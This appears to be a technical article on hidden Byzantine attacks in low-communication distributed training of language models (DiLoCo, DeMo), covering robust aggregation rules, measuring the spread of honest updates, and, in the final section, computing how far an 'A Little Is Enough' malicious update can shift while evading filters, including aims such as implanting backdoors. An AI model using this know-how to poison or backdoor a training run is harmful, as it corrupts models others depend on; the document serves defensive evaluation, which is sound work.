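# Attacks hidden in the spread of honest updates when training synchronises rarely

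## Infrequent synchronisation, robust aggregation and the question of hidden attacks

Distributed training splits the training of one neural network across many machines. Each machine, or worker, trains on its own share of the data and sends updates to an aggregator, which combines them into a single change to a shared model. When the workers belong to different people, some may send false updates on purpose. Computer scientists call these malicious workers Byzantine, a term from older work on unreliable networks.

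The usual protection against malicious updates is an aggregation rule that ignores or discounts updates far from the rest. A hidden attack gets past this rule by sending an update that differs from honest ones by no more than they differ from each other. Most of the theory about such attacks concerns workers that send one gradient after every step. In many training runs over the internet, each worker instead trains alone for tens or hundreds of steps and then sends the total change. It is not obvious whether this helps or hinders a hidden attacker.

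### Data-parallel training, DiLoCo and DeMo

In ordinary data-parallel training, every worker holds a copy of the same model. At each step, a worker computes a gradient, the direction in parameter space in which the model's error rises fastest, on its own batch of data. The workers average their gradients and each takes one step against the average, which keeps their copies identical. They must therefore exchange data at every step, and the amount grows with the size of the model. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024) put it at terabytes per step for the largest models in *DeMo*. Because of this traffic, such training normally needs machines in one building with very fast links.

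DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, cuts the number of exchanges by a factor of H, the number of local steps. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, set out one round as follows:

1. Every worker copies the shared parameters θ.
2. Worker i takes H steps on its own data with AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, and arrives at parameters θᵢ.
3. The worker sends its pseudo-gradient, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
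4. The aggregator averages the n pseudo-gradients into Δ.
5. An outer optimiser applies Δ to θ, and the next round starts from the result.

The order of subtraction in step 3 lets the outer optimiser treat Δ exactly like a gradient, since moving against Δ takes the shared model towards where the workers ended up. The outer optimiser uses Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running buffer b of past aggregates. *SNOO* (Kallusky, Nandavanam and colleagues, 2025) gives the updates as b ← βb + Δ for the buffer and θ ← θ − η(βb + Δ) for the parameters, where η is the outer learning rate and β the momentum. The buffer matters to a defender because whatever gets into one round's aggregate keeps moving the model, with fading strength, for many rounds afterwards.

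Douillard and colleagues chose η = 0.7 and β = 0.9. Their main run used 8 workers and H = 500, so 64,000 local steps took only 128 rounds. They also varied H from 50 to 2,000 and found that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was only 2.9% higher at H = 1,000 than at H = 50. Kale, Douillard and Donchev (2025), in *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo*, give 50 to 100 as typical values of H. Even when all workers are honest, local models diverge further as H rises, and results worsen, as Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*. Setting H = 1 with plain gradient descent as the inner optimiser gives ordinary data-parallel training, which is the natural baseline for what follows.

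DeMo (Decoupled Momentum Optimization) reduces traffic differently. Each worker keeps its own momentum buffer, a decaying sum of its past gradients, and never synchronises it in full. At every step, the worker splits the buffer into blocks, applies a discrete cosine transform (the operation behind JPEG compression), sends only the k largest coefficients in each block, and subtracts what it sent from the buffer. The remainder builds up until it is large enough to send. The aggregator adds the coefficients together and reverses the transform, and in the main version of the algorithm the model then moves by the sign of each entry. DeMo workers communicate at every step, so their models do not drift apart, but a single message can still carry gradients from many earlier steps and is in that sense an accumulated update. Sending only the largest coefficients also causes a problem for some defences,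 because if fewer than half the workers send a given coefficient and the aggregator fills the gaps with zeros, the median for that coefficient is zero.

Organisers have used both methods to train large models, at first with participants they had approved. INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, used DiLoCo, and Psyche Consilience, with 40 billion, used DeMo. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) then described a 72-billion-parameter run that anyone with the hardware could join. The run used a compressed variant of DiLoCo with H = 30. A validator scored a sample of the pseudo-gradients by how much they lowered the model's loss on small batches of data, and the system rescaled contributions relative to their median length so that no participant could dominate by sending a very long one. Rescaling does not protect against a pseudo-gradient of ordinary length that points slightly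 in the wrong direction.

### Why the mean fails and what replaces it

A plain mean offers no protection. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that one malicious worker who knows the other updates can force any weighted sum of them to equal any vector U. For the mean, if the honest workers send x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, the attacker sends nU − (x₁ + … + xₙ₋₁), and the average is U. The proof applies to both gradients and pseudo-gradients.

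Robust rules limit that pull. The six that matter most here are these, with m the number of malicious workers the rule must withstand:

- The coordinate-wise median takes, for each parameter separately, the median of the n values.
- The trimmed mean drops the m largest and m smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed both this rule and the median.
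- Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, gives each update a score, the sum of its squared distances to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours, and outputs the one update with the lowest score.
- Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, obtained their best guarantee when it averages n − m of them.
- Bulyan, in the version that Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, describe, runs Krum repeatedly to select n − 2m updates and then averages, for each parameter, the n − 4m selected values closest to the median.
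- The geometric median is the vector z that minimises the sum of distances ‖z − xᵢ‖ to all the updates. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) computes it with a smoothed version of Weiszfeld's algorithm, an iterative method.

Suppose, for example, that the model has one parameter and six honest workers send updates of 8, 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12, which average 10. A seventh, malicious worker first sends −60 and then sends 8 instead.

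| Rule (n = 7, m = 1) | Output if the attacker sends −60 | Output if the attacker sends 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 9.71 |
| Median | 10 | 10 |
| Trimmed mean | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Krum | 10 | 9 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging six | 10 | 9.33 |

(The geometric median of single numbers is just the median. Bulyan's answer depends on how it breaks ties.)

The crude attack badly distorts the mean but barely affects the other rules. The modest attack harms Krum and multi-Krum more than the crude one does. With two workers at 8, the honest worker at 9 has the closest neighbours, so Krum picks it. Multi-Krum discards the honest worker at 12 as the outlier. The trimmed mean gives 9.6 under either attack, because a low value of any size makes it drop the honest 12 at the other end. The median holds up partly by luck, since two honest workers happened to agree on 10.

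If the honest values lay three times as far from 10, and the attacker moved out to 4 to match, every error in the right-hand column would triple. This link between honest spread and error is general. According to *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (2025), most leading rules share a guarantee in which the largest honest deviation bounds the error. Bareilles and colleagues define a rule's robustness coefficient as the largest possible ratio of its squared error to s², where the honest spread s is the root-mean-square distance of honest updates from their mean. They show that no rule can have a coefficient below m/(n − 2m). With n = 20 workers, m = 4 of them malicious, this minimum is 1/3, so every rule's worst-case error is at least 0.58s. For multi-Krum in the same setting, their bounds put the worst-case error between about 1.15s and 2.1s.

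The effect of an error of that size depends on the strength of the honest signal. An error of one unit hardly disturbs an update of length 100 but can cancel an update of length 1. The relevant measure is therefore the spread-to-signal ratio R = s/‖μ‖, where μ is the honest mean. Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for Krum holds only when R is below a threshold that depends on n and m. For 20 workers with 4 malicious, their formula gives a threshold of about 0.1. Krum may well work above this threshold, but without the guarantee.

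### Who the attacker is

An evaluation means little unless it states what the malicious workers can do, starting with how many there are. No aggregation rule can give a guarantee once half the workers are malicious, and some rules lose their guarantees much earlier. With m malicious workers out of n, Krum requires 2m + 2 < n, and Bulyan requires m to be at most (n − 3)/4. These limits matter in DiLoCo-style runs because a "worker" is often a whole cluster and there may be only a few. With 8 workers, Krum tolerates two malicious ones and Bulyan tolerates one, which is 12.5% of the total. If the aggregator uses only a sample of workers each round, the limit has to hold within the sample too. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) shows that small samples will, with high probability, contain a malicious majority in some round.

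It is safest to assume that attackers collude, because one person can register several workers on an open network. Some aggregation rules withstand a single attacker but not two working together. One example, considered by Blanchard and colleagues, is a simpler relative of Krum that picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Two attackers can defeat it if one sends a distant vector that pulls the centre of the updates away and the other submits an update at the new centre.

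Much of the theory, including that of Blanchard and colleagues and of Yin and colleagues, assumes that attackers know everything about the system. Baruch and colleagues showed that they can manage with less. If all workers draw data from the same distribution, the malicious ones can compute honest updates on their own data and estimate the mean and spread from those. The estimate gets worse when there are few malicious workers, or when the workers' data differ in lasting ways (heterogeneity). An evaluator should check the upload procedure before assuming this weaker attacker. In Covenant-72B, participants put their pseudo-gradients in online storage at locations visible to everyone on the network, so a worker who waited might be able to read the others' before sending its own, unless the protocol prevents it. It is sensible to test both an attacker who sees everything, for a worst-case bound,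 and one who sees only its own data, for a realistic estimate.

Participants usually run published code, so the attacker knows the aggregation rule. Baruch and colleagues also used the same malicious update against several rules, which suggests that keeping the rule secret would give little protection.

Attackers can also have different aims. The crudest is to stop training altogether, which Baruch and colleagues find rather uninteresting because the operator will notice and can start blocking workers. Slowing training is harder to spot. Nobody trains a model of this size twice, so there is no clean run to compare with, and a somewhat worse model than planned looks like the result of poorly chosen settings. The most worrying aim is to implant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. In Baruch and colleagues' experiments on small image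 classifiers, 20% malicious workers were enough to implant backdoors without hurting accuracy, or to cut one model's accuracy by 50% when the aim was damage.

R is the right measure for attacks meant to stop or slow training, because the attacker has to push against the honest signal. A backdoor, however, can use directions in which honest updates hardly move the model. In such a direction, a shift that is tiny compared with the whole of μ may be the largest change round after round, in which case a low R is only weak reassurance.

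### What changes when updates accumulate

After 500 local steps, honest workers have moved further apart than after one, so s is larger, and so is the allowed shift (the largest distance from the honest mean at which a malicious update still passes the filter). This is why infrequent synchronisation raises concern, but the honest signal also grows over those 500 steps, and the attacker gets one chance to interfere where data-parallel training would have given 500.

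Suppose a rule lets through a shift of c·s per round, where c depends on the rule and on n and m. N local steps take N/H rounds, so shifts in a constant direction add up to (N/H)·c·s, before outer momentum. If s and ‖μ‖ both grow in exact proportion to H, multiplying H by ten makes each shift ten times as long and leaves a tenth as many rounds, so accumulation changes neither the total shift nor the total honest progress. Accumulation gives the attacker more scope if R rises with H, and less if R falls. It could also give the attacker more scope if one large jump harms the model more than many small pushes of the same total length, since honest workers cannot correct the model partway through the jump.

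The question is whether a larger H increases the harm that malicious workers can do without detection, when the rule, n, m and the total number of local steps are held fixed.

Existing theory does not settle whether synchronising less often helps the attacker or the defender. Allouah and colleagues proved that the lasting error from malicious workers is at most of order (m/n)(σ²/H + ζ²), where H is the number of local steps between synchronisations, σ² measures the random noise in gradients and ζ² measures the heterogeneity between workers. By this bound, more local steps help the defender, but heterogeneity sets a floor on the error. They contrast it with an earlier bound by Data and Diggavi that grows in proportion to H. The two results are consistent because both are upper bounds, and the later one is tighter. However, the later result requires carefully chosen step sizes and assumes plain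 gradient descent on each worker with no outer momentum. It therefore does not cover DiLoCo, which uses AdamW for the local steps and Nesterov momentum for the outer step.

An evaluator should first measure honest workers alone, recording s and ‖μ‖ at the H the run will use and at H = 1 for comparison. The evaluator can then compute the shift that the chosen rule allows for each known attack, and add up these shifts over the planned number of rounds, including outer momentum. The next step is a test run with simulated attackers, because the sums don't account for how honest workers respond once the model has moved. Defences should be chosen last, because the run may need a rule that copes with a large spread or one that catches a small push in the same direction every round, and the evaluator can't tell which without the measurements.

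## Measuring the honest spread and how it changes with local steps

Hidden attacks stay within the spread of honest workers' updates, so the evaluator has to measure that spread first. This requires workers that are certain to be honest. In practice, the evaluator simulates them before the run opens, because an open network may already contain attackers, whose updates would inflate the spread.

### What to record

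Suppose n honest workers start a round from the same parameters and send updates x₁, …, xₙ, whose average is x̄. Four quantities are worth recording:

- The per-coordinate standard deviation sⱼ is the standard deviation, across workers, of their values for parameter j. Rules that work parameter by parameter, such as the median and the trimmed mean, depend on it.
- The honest spread s combines these into a single distance, with s² equal to the sum of all the sⱼ². The usual estimate of s² adds up the squared distances ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² and divides by n − 1. Krum and other distance-based rules depend on s.
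- The spread-to-signal ratio is R = s/‖μ‖.
- The pairwise cosine similarity is xᵢ·xⱼ/(‖xᵢ‖‖xⱼ‖), averaged over all pairs of workers. It is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

R is easy to underestimate when there are few workers. The average x̄ contains leftover noise as well as μ, so its squared length is ‖μ‖² + s²/n on average. With 8 workers and a true R of 3, dividing s by ‖x̄‖ gives about 2.1. If the workers had nothing in common, it would give about √8, or 2.8, so this estimate barely distinguishes a weak signal from none. Subtracting s²/n from ‖x̄‖² gives an unbiased estimate of ‖μ‖². This equals the average inner product xᵢ·xⱼ over all pairs of workers, which is often easier to compute.

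Some training systems already log enough to work this out. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLoCo*, adjust H during a DiLoCo run with the help of two numbers per round: the mean squared length of the pseudo-gradients, D, and a coherence score, C = n‖x̄‖²/D. They show that D and C together fix the mean squared distance of the workers' end points from their average. Adding the correction for small n gives

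R² = (n − C)/(C − 1).

C equals n when all workers agree perfectly and is about 1 when they share no signal. With 8 workers, C = 1.7 means R = 3. Measurement and control together took about 0.3% of training time in the paper's main run, so overhead is no reason to skip the measurement.

The evaluator should measure updates as the aggregator receives them. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) reduce traffic by sending three layers at a time and rounding each value to 4 bits. The rounding adds to the spread. A filter in such a system compares only three-layer fragments, so it needs a separate R for each fragment.

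### Getting R from the cosine

Published measurements of DiLoCo runs come as cosines, so it is useful to be able to convert them. Write each update as the honest mean plus a deviation, xᵢ = μ + eᵢ, and assume that the deviations are independent of each other, average to zero and have the same typical length s. The inner product of two updates is then ‖μ‖² on average, because the terms containing deviations cancel out. The squared length of one update is ‖μ‖² + s² on average. With deviations spread over very many parameters, both quantities stay close to these averages, so

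cos ≈ ‖μ‖²/(‖μ‖² + s²) = 1/(1 + R²).

Solving for R gives R ≈ √(1/cos − 1). A cosine of 0.5 means R = 1, and a cosine of 0.1 means R = 3. Krum's guarantee for 20 workers with 4 malicious needs R below about 0.1, which means a cosine above 0.99. When the cosine is close to zero, small changes in it change R a lot. A cosine of 0.01 gives an R of about 10, and a cosine of 0.001 gives about 32. A plot that shows the cosine as "roughly zero" therefore sets a lower limit on R but no upper limit.

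The formula cannot produce a negative cosine, since 1/(1 + R²) is always positive. A negative average means that the deviations are not independent and that workers tend to deviate in opposite directions. Lasting differences between a few workers have this effect. Suppose two workers' data pull them in different directions, so that one always ends up at μ + d and the other at μ − d. Their cosine is (‖μ‖² − ‖d‖²)/(‖μ‖² + ‖d‖²), which is negative when the lasting difference d is longer than the common movement μ. If d is 11% longer than μ, the cosine is −0.1. With more workers the average cannot be as negative, because n updates of equal length cannot have an average cosine below −1/(n − 1), which is −0.14 for 8 workers.

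When the measured average is zero or negative, so is the estimate of ‖μ‖², and R has no sensible value. The evaluator should then report the cosine and treat the honest signal as too weak to measure with that many workers.

### Why accumulation should make R smaller

In the simplest model of a round, a worker adds up H gradients. Each gradient has the same mean, of length g, plus independent noise of typical length σ. The means all point the same way, so their sum has length Hg. The noise partly cancels, and its sum has a typical length of only √H·σ. Dividing one by the other gives

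R = σ/(g√H).

Relative spread therefore falls as 1/√H. The learning rate multiplies the signal and the noise equally and drops out.

Heterogeneity changes the result. If each worker's data add a fixed offset of length ζ to every gradient, the offsets do not cancel over the round and grow to Hζ. The total spread becomes s = √(Hσ² + H²ζ²), and

R = √(σ²/H + ζ²)/g.

The expression under the root also appears in Allouah and colleagues' error bound. The table gives results for both cases at g = 0.1 and σ = 1, values at which a single gradient is mostly noise.

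| H | Length of honest mean | s, no heterogeneity | R, no heterogeneity | s, ζ = 0.1 | R, ζ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1.005 | 10.05 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 14.1 | 1.41 |
| 500 | 50 | 22.4 | 0.45 | 54.8 | 1.10 |

Without heterogeneity, going from 1 to 500 local steps makes s 22 times larger and R 22 times smaller. An attacker limited to some multiple of s can shift its update much further at H = 500, but that shift is much smaller relative to the honest updates. On this model, people who worry about large pseudo-gradients are confusing absolute distance with relative distance.

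With heterogeneity, R cannot fall below ζ/g, which is 1 in this example. The noise and the heterogeneity contribute equally when H = σ²/ζ², here 100. Beyond that point, extra local steps help the defender little. Raising H from 100 to 500 lowers R only from 1.41 to 1.10.

Batch size affects R through σ, because averaging over b examples divides the noise by √b. In this model, H local steps with batch size b therefore give the same R as one gradient with batch size Hb. The number of workers does not appear in the formula, but it can affect R by changing each worker's batch size. Horoi and colleagues follow the common practice of fixing the total batch and dividing it among the workers. For their smallest model the total is about 524,000 tokens, so each worker gets about 65,500 with 8 workers and about 4,100 with 128. Each worker's σ is then four times higher with 128 workers than with 8. An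 evaluator who measured the spread on 8 simulated workers would greatly underestimate it for a run with 128, unless the simulation used the smaller batch.

### What breaks the model

The model treats the mean gradient as constant over the round, but the gradient changes as the worker moves. In a direction where the loss is shaped like a bowl with curvature λ, each step at local learning rate γ closes a fraction γλ of the remaining distance to the bottom. If γλ = 0.01, the worker has gone 63% of the way after 100 steps and 99% after 500, and the honest mean practically stops growing. The noise also stops growing, because the gradient pulls stray workers back. With g = 0.1 at the start and σ = 1, R is 1.04 at H = 100 and 0.71 at H = 500, and it stays at 0.71 with further training. The simple model gives R = 0.45 at H = 500, and its R keeps falling as H grows.

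Agarwala (2026), in *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers*, derives this kind of split exactly for linear regression, with plain gradient descent as both the inner and outer optimiser. After a round, the expected error has a deterministic part, which depends on (1 − γλ)^H, and a noise part, which builds up over the local steps and which averaging divides by the number of workers. The noise part is a sum of terms. In the leading term, noise enters only once, as in the √H model. In the others, noise from an early step increases the noise at later ones. When more workers share a fixed total batch, the leading term stays the same but all the others grow, so separate local training produces more noise than one worker using the whole batch. Agarwala suggests dividing the inner learning rate by the square root of the number of workers and raising the outer rate to compensate. That would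 change s too, so the evaluator has to measure it with the learning rates the run will use.

Curvature can also drive workers apart. On a ridge, where the loss falls away on both sides, two workers that start together may move down opposite sides. The average gradient across the ridge is close to zero, so this direction adds little to the mean update, while the gap between the workers grows by a constant factor at every step. If a large enough share of the workers' movement is in such directions, R rises with H. R also rises if the mean path keeps turning, because the steps partly cancel and ‖μ‖ grows more slowly than H. Either effect would allow a larger shift to be hidden in accumulated updates than in single gradients, in relative as well as absolute terms.

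AdamW causes a different problem, unrelated to the number of steps. It divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so parameters with tiny gradients move about as far as parameters with large ones. Suppose a model has 100 parameters, where one has a mean gradient of 1 and noise of 1, and the other 99 have a mean gradient of 0 and noise of 0.01. For the raw gradient, R is about 1, because the 99 noisy parameters contribute very little. After rescaling, those 99 parameters contribute most of the noise, and R is about 14. An evaluator who compared raw gradients at H = 1 with AdamW pseudo-gradients at H = 500 might attribute this increase to accumulation when it comes from the rescaling. The comparison should include a single AdamW step as well as the raw gradient.

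AdamW's weight decay can also make R look better. At every step, it shrinks all the weights by a small proportion that is the same on every worker. At the peak learning rate and the decay setting in He and colleagues' pretraining run, 500 steps shrink the weights by about 2%. This adds to the common movement and raises the cosine, although the workers have learned nothing from their data through this shrinkage.

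The noise in successive gradients may also be correlated, for example when a worker reads similar documents one after another. If the correlation between neighbouring steps is ρ and decays geometrically, the variance of a long sum is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times its value under the model. For ρ = 0.5 this multiplies R by about 1.7, though R still falls as 1/√H. A correlation that lasts the whole round does not average out, so it acts like heterogeneity. DiLoCo has some carry-over between rounds because workers keep their own AdamW buffers after synchronising, as Horoi and colleagues point out.

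The formula hardly applies to DeMo, which has no fixed H because a coefficient may represent one step or many. The messages are also sparse. If two workers' selections overlap in only a tenth of their coefficients, and the coefficients are of similar size, the cosine cannot be much above 0.1 even if the shared values are identical. The conversion would then give R = 3, which suggests that the workers' values differ strongly, when the workers differ mostly in which coefficients they send. Suppose 3 workers out of 10 send the value 1 for some coefficient and the others send nothing. An aggregator that fills in zeros computes a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.48, even though the senders all sent the same value. For sparse messages, the evaluator should record the overlap between workers, the spread among senders, and the spread with zeros filled in.

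### The variance-to-norm condition

Researchers studied R for single gradients, under the name variance-to-norm ratio, long before anyone applied it to DiLoCo. *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) gives the general condition from the older robustness proofs, which is that R must not exceed a constant that depends on the aggregation rule, n and m. If this holds, the rule's average output has a positive component along the true gradient whatever the malicious workers send, so training continues to reduce the loss on average. The proofs also require limits on the size of the output. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, but Guerraoui and colleagues described it as the only theoretical test available at the time for this kind of resilience.

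The constant varies enormously between rules. Minimum-diameter averaging (MDA) looks for the n − m updates that lie closest together, in the sense that the largest distance between any two of them is as small as possible, and averages those. Its condition is R < (n − m)/(2m), which is the same as

m/n < 1/(1 + 2R).

This lets us convert a measured R into the proportion of malicious workers that MDA's guarantee covers. The guarantee covers fewer than 5% at R = 10, up to 14% at R = 3, and up to a third at R = 1. In the √H model without heterogeneity, 100 local steps would reduce R from 10 to 1, raising the proportion covered from under 5% to a third. However, the proof assumes that all honest workers draw from the same distribution, so it does not apply directly to heterogeneous data.

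In *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis (2019) checked whether real gradients met these conditions. They estimated the ratio for several batch sizes over the first 100 steps of training an image classifier. Multi-Krum's condition failed at every batch size they tried, up to 256. MDA's condition held with one malicious worker, even at a batch size of 32, but failed with five malicious workers at 256. They also showed that an attacker could exploit the failure to reduce the model's accuracy.

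For 18 workers with 5 malicious, MDA needs R below 1.3, while El Mhamdi and colleagues say Multi-Krum needs a value like 0.08. Noise falls with the square root of the batch size, so a batch that only just met MDA's condition would have to be about 260 times larger to meet Multi-Krum's. Nobody would use such a batch for a single gradient, but 260 local steps could average out as much noise if the simple model held. The earlier finding that typical gradients fail these conditions therefore does not show that pseudo-gradients fail them too.

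In the same work, El Mhamdi and colleagues kept several copies of the aggregator, which could drift apart because malicious workers could send different gradients to each. They calculated that the copies could safely run for at most 1/(3γl) steps before synchronising, where γ is the initial learning rate and l limits how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. Beyond that, the drift could break MDA's condition. If γl is 0.01, the limit is 33 steps. This worst-case calculation is for aggregators rather than workers, but the same product of learning rate, curvature and number of steps determines when the √H model stops working.

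Noise that workers add on purpose, for example to protect private data, also counts towards R. Guerraoui and colleagues found that when workers add privacy noise to their gradients, the batch size has to grow with the square root of the number of parameters, or the tolerable share of malicious workers has to shrink accordingly. For a model with a billion parameters, that square root is about 32,000.

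Newer guarantees, such as those based on the robustness coefficient, need no threshold for R.

### Cosines in DiLoCo-style runs

The most useful published measurements of pseudo-gradients come from Douillard and colleagues' Streaming DiLoCo experiments. They trained language models with 35 million to 4 billion parameters on C4, a web text dataset, and measured the cosine similarity between the workers' pseudo-gradients throughout training. Their main runs used two workers, with H = 30 or 100. The cosine started at about 0.1, stayed near 0 for most of training and ended at about −0.1. The embeddings, which turn words into vectors, followed the same pattern as the rest of the model. Larger models had lower cosines overall, but the first transformer layer had a clearly higher cosine than the others at every model size.

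By the conversion above, R was about 3 at the start. During the long middle stretch the cosine rounded to 0.0, so it was below 0.05 and R was above 4.4. The honest workers therefore disagreed several times as much as they agreed for most of the run. At the end, R no longer had a meaningful value. Krum's guarantee would not apply at any point in the run, and MDA's would cover about 14% malicious workers at the start and at most 10% afterwards.

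Lasting differences between the two workers' data could explain the negative cosines at the end. As the shared model approaches the best average fit to both datasets, the movement common to both workers shrinks, but each worker's data still move the model away from that fit. With only two workers, these movements are in exactly opposite directions. Douillard and colleagues connect the negative values with a late "fluctuation phase", which fits this account but does not confirm it. The effect would probably be weaker with more workers, because the average pairwise cosine between n workers' updates cannot fall below −1/(n − 1).

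An operator cannot conclude from a good loss curve that the spread is small. At 35 million parameters, Streaming DiLoCo with H = 100 ended with a loss of 3.56, against 3.51 for ordinary data-parallel training. At 1 billion parameters, the losses were 2.50 and 2.49. The penalty shrank with model size even though the cosines fell, so honest training can evidently succeed with nearly unrelated pseudo-gradients.

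The measurements do not show whether the cosines are low because workers drift apart over 100 local steps, since Douillard and colleagues broke the cosines down by model size and by layer, not by H. Suppose the cosine at H = 100 is 0.05. If noise averages out as in the √H model, R was ten times higher at H = 1 and the cosine there was about 0.0005, so accumulating local steps raised the cosine about a hundredfold. If the cosine at H = 1 was instead 0.3, accumulation removed most of the agreement between workers. A cosine of 0.05 at H = 100 is consistent with both cases, which have opposite implications for the defender.

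### Is a long round noisier or a short one?

Papers from 2026 appear to disagree on how the honest spread changes with the number of local steps, H. Shah and Sun (2026), in *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay*, write that a smaller H gives noisier pseudo-gradients. They raise this as a possible objection to their own experiments, which mostly used H = 8. Horoi and colleagues attribute the worse results at large H to local models diverging, which makes their average less like the result of tightly synchronised training.

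Much of the disagreement arises because the two statements concern different quantities. One is about noise relative to signal, R, and the other is about divergence, s. In the table above, R falls while s rises, so both statements are true. Douillard and colleagues had already noted both effects in 2025, writing that a very small H produces short, noisy pseudo-gradients and a very large H lets the workers drift apart.

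Horoi and colleagues' point about the average, though, concerns μ itself. All the workers could agree perfectly, with R = 0, and still end up somewhere that synchronised training would not have gone. That would hurt the model without giving an attacker more spread to hide in. So worse loss at large H is poor evidence that R has increased.

The evidence on how R changes with H is thin. When Shah and Sun repeated their comparison of outer optimisers at H = 30 on a small model, the ranking stayed the same and the differences between the optimisers shrank slightly. They had expected this from smoother pseudo-gradients, but it is at best indirect evidence about R. In He and colleagues' main run, with 8 workers and 215 million parameters, the controller lengthened the rounds from 500 to 750 steps and never had to shorten them because of a loss of coherence. This looks encouraging for long rounds,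 but the controller could have missed a slow decline because it lengthened rounds in small increments and reset its standard of comparison after every change. It only tried a longer round if the learning rates in it added up to at most 1.15 times the total for a round of the current length. The learning rate was also falling during all of these increases, and He and colleagues argue that workers tolerate longer rounds as each step gets smaller. The run therefore does not show how R would change if H rose at a constant learning rate.

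### Sweeping over H

An evaluator can fill this gap fairly cheaply, because a long round contains all the shorter ones. The procedure is as follows:

1. Save the shared model and the workers' AdamW buffers early, midway and late in an honest training run.
2. From each of these checkpoints, start about 20 simulated honest workers, with the batch size, learning rate and type of data that real workers will have.
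3. Let each worker train for the longest H under consideration, and save its parameters after, say, 1, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 500 steps.
4. At each of these points, subtract the worker's parameters from the checkpoint to get its pseudo-gradient, and compute s, ‖μ‖, R, the mean cosine and the per-coordinate standard deviations, for the whole model and for each layer.

With three checkpoints, this comes to 30,000 worker-steps. The main run in the original DiLoCo paper took 512,000, so the sweep would have added about 6%. Using 20 simulated workers makes sense even if the real run will have only 8, because the small-sample problems with R lessen as n grows. Each worker should still process the batch that one of the 8 would.

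The next step is to plot R against H on log-log axes. A slope of −1/2 means that the noise is averaging out and longer rounds favour the defender. A flat line means that heterogeneity or curvature dominates, so lengthening the round doesn't change the attacker's relative room. A rising line means that accumulated updates give a hidden attack more scope in each round, and the evaluator should consider a smaller H before trying more sophisticated aggregation rules.

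To find out why the line flattens, the evaluator can run two workers on each data source, with different random batches. Workers with the same data share the common movement and the lasting offset of that source, while workers with different data share only the common movement. The average inner product of updates for same-source pairs minus the average for different-source pairs therefore estimates the squared length of the lasting offset, which is H²ζ² in the simple model. If this accounts for most of s², mixing the data more evenly between workers will reduce the spread, but a larger batch will not.

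The sweep can't show whether the curves depend on the value of H used in training, because all the checkpoints come from a run with a single value. A model trained with H = 500 throughout may have reached a different kind of region from one trained with H = 30. Two short honest runs, one at each end of the range and with the same total number of local steps, are enough to check for this dependence.

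R will probably differ between the three checkpoints, and the Streaming DiLoCo cosines suggest that it rises as training goes on. An average over the whole run would hide the period when an attacker has the most room. The evaluator should keep the values for each stage and layer separate, and calculate the allowed shift from the stage with the highest R.

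## Computing the allowed shift for A Little Is Enough

Once the evaluator has measured the honest spread, the next step is to work out how far a malicious update can sit from the honest mean without a filter removing it. A Little Is Enough, the attack that Baruch and colleagues published in 2019, is the usual starting point because it needs only a mean and a standard deviation for each parameter. All the malicious workers send the same update, whose value for parameter j is

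μⱼ + z·sⱼ.

Here μⱼ and sⱼ are the honest mean and standard deviation for that parameter, and z is a single multiplier that the attacker chooses for all parameters. Subtracting z·sⱼ works equally well. The squared deviations add up to z² times the sum of the sⱼ², so the whole update lies at a distance of z·s from the honest mean. At z = 1 it is as far from the mean as a typical honest update.

### From worker counts to z

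Baruch and colleagues derive z from what the attacker needs to control the median. If more than half of all workers report the malicious value or something beyond it, the malicious value becomes the median. The attacker supplies m of these workers, so the number of honest workers that must happen to lie further out is

q = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Baruch and colleagues then assume that honest values follow a normal distribution. They take the largest z for which Φ(z) < (n − q)/n, where Φ(z) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above the mean.

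The example in "A Little Is Enough" has 50 workers, 24 of them malicious. A majority is 26, so q = 26 − 24 = 2. The right-hand side is 48/50 = 0.96, and a table of the normal distribution gives z = 1.75.

This overstates what the attacker can do, because the two helpers must come from the 26 honest workers, not all 50. At z = 1.75, only 4% of honest values lie further out, or about one worker in 26. A peer reviewer of Baruch and colleagues' NeurIPS submission wrote the limit as (n − m − q)/(n − m), which counts only honest workers, so the submission had probably corrected the formula. In the example, the corrected limit is 24/26 = 0.923, which lowers z to 1.43, so that two honest workers lie further out on average.

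On average, two of the 26 honest values exceed 1.43 standard deviations, but if the values are independent, at least two do so only about 60% of the time. At least two exceed 1.75 only 28% of the time. Baruch and colleagues' statement that the malicious value becomes the median "with high probability" is therefore too strong. In a model with a million parameters, the malicious value at the corrected z of 1.43 becomes the median for roughly 600,000 of them, and the median is somewhat lower for the rest.

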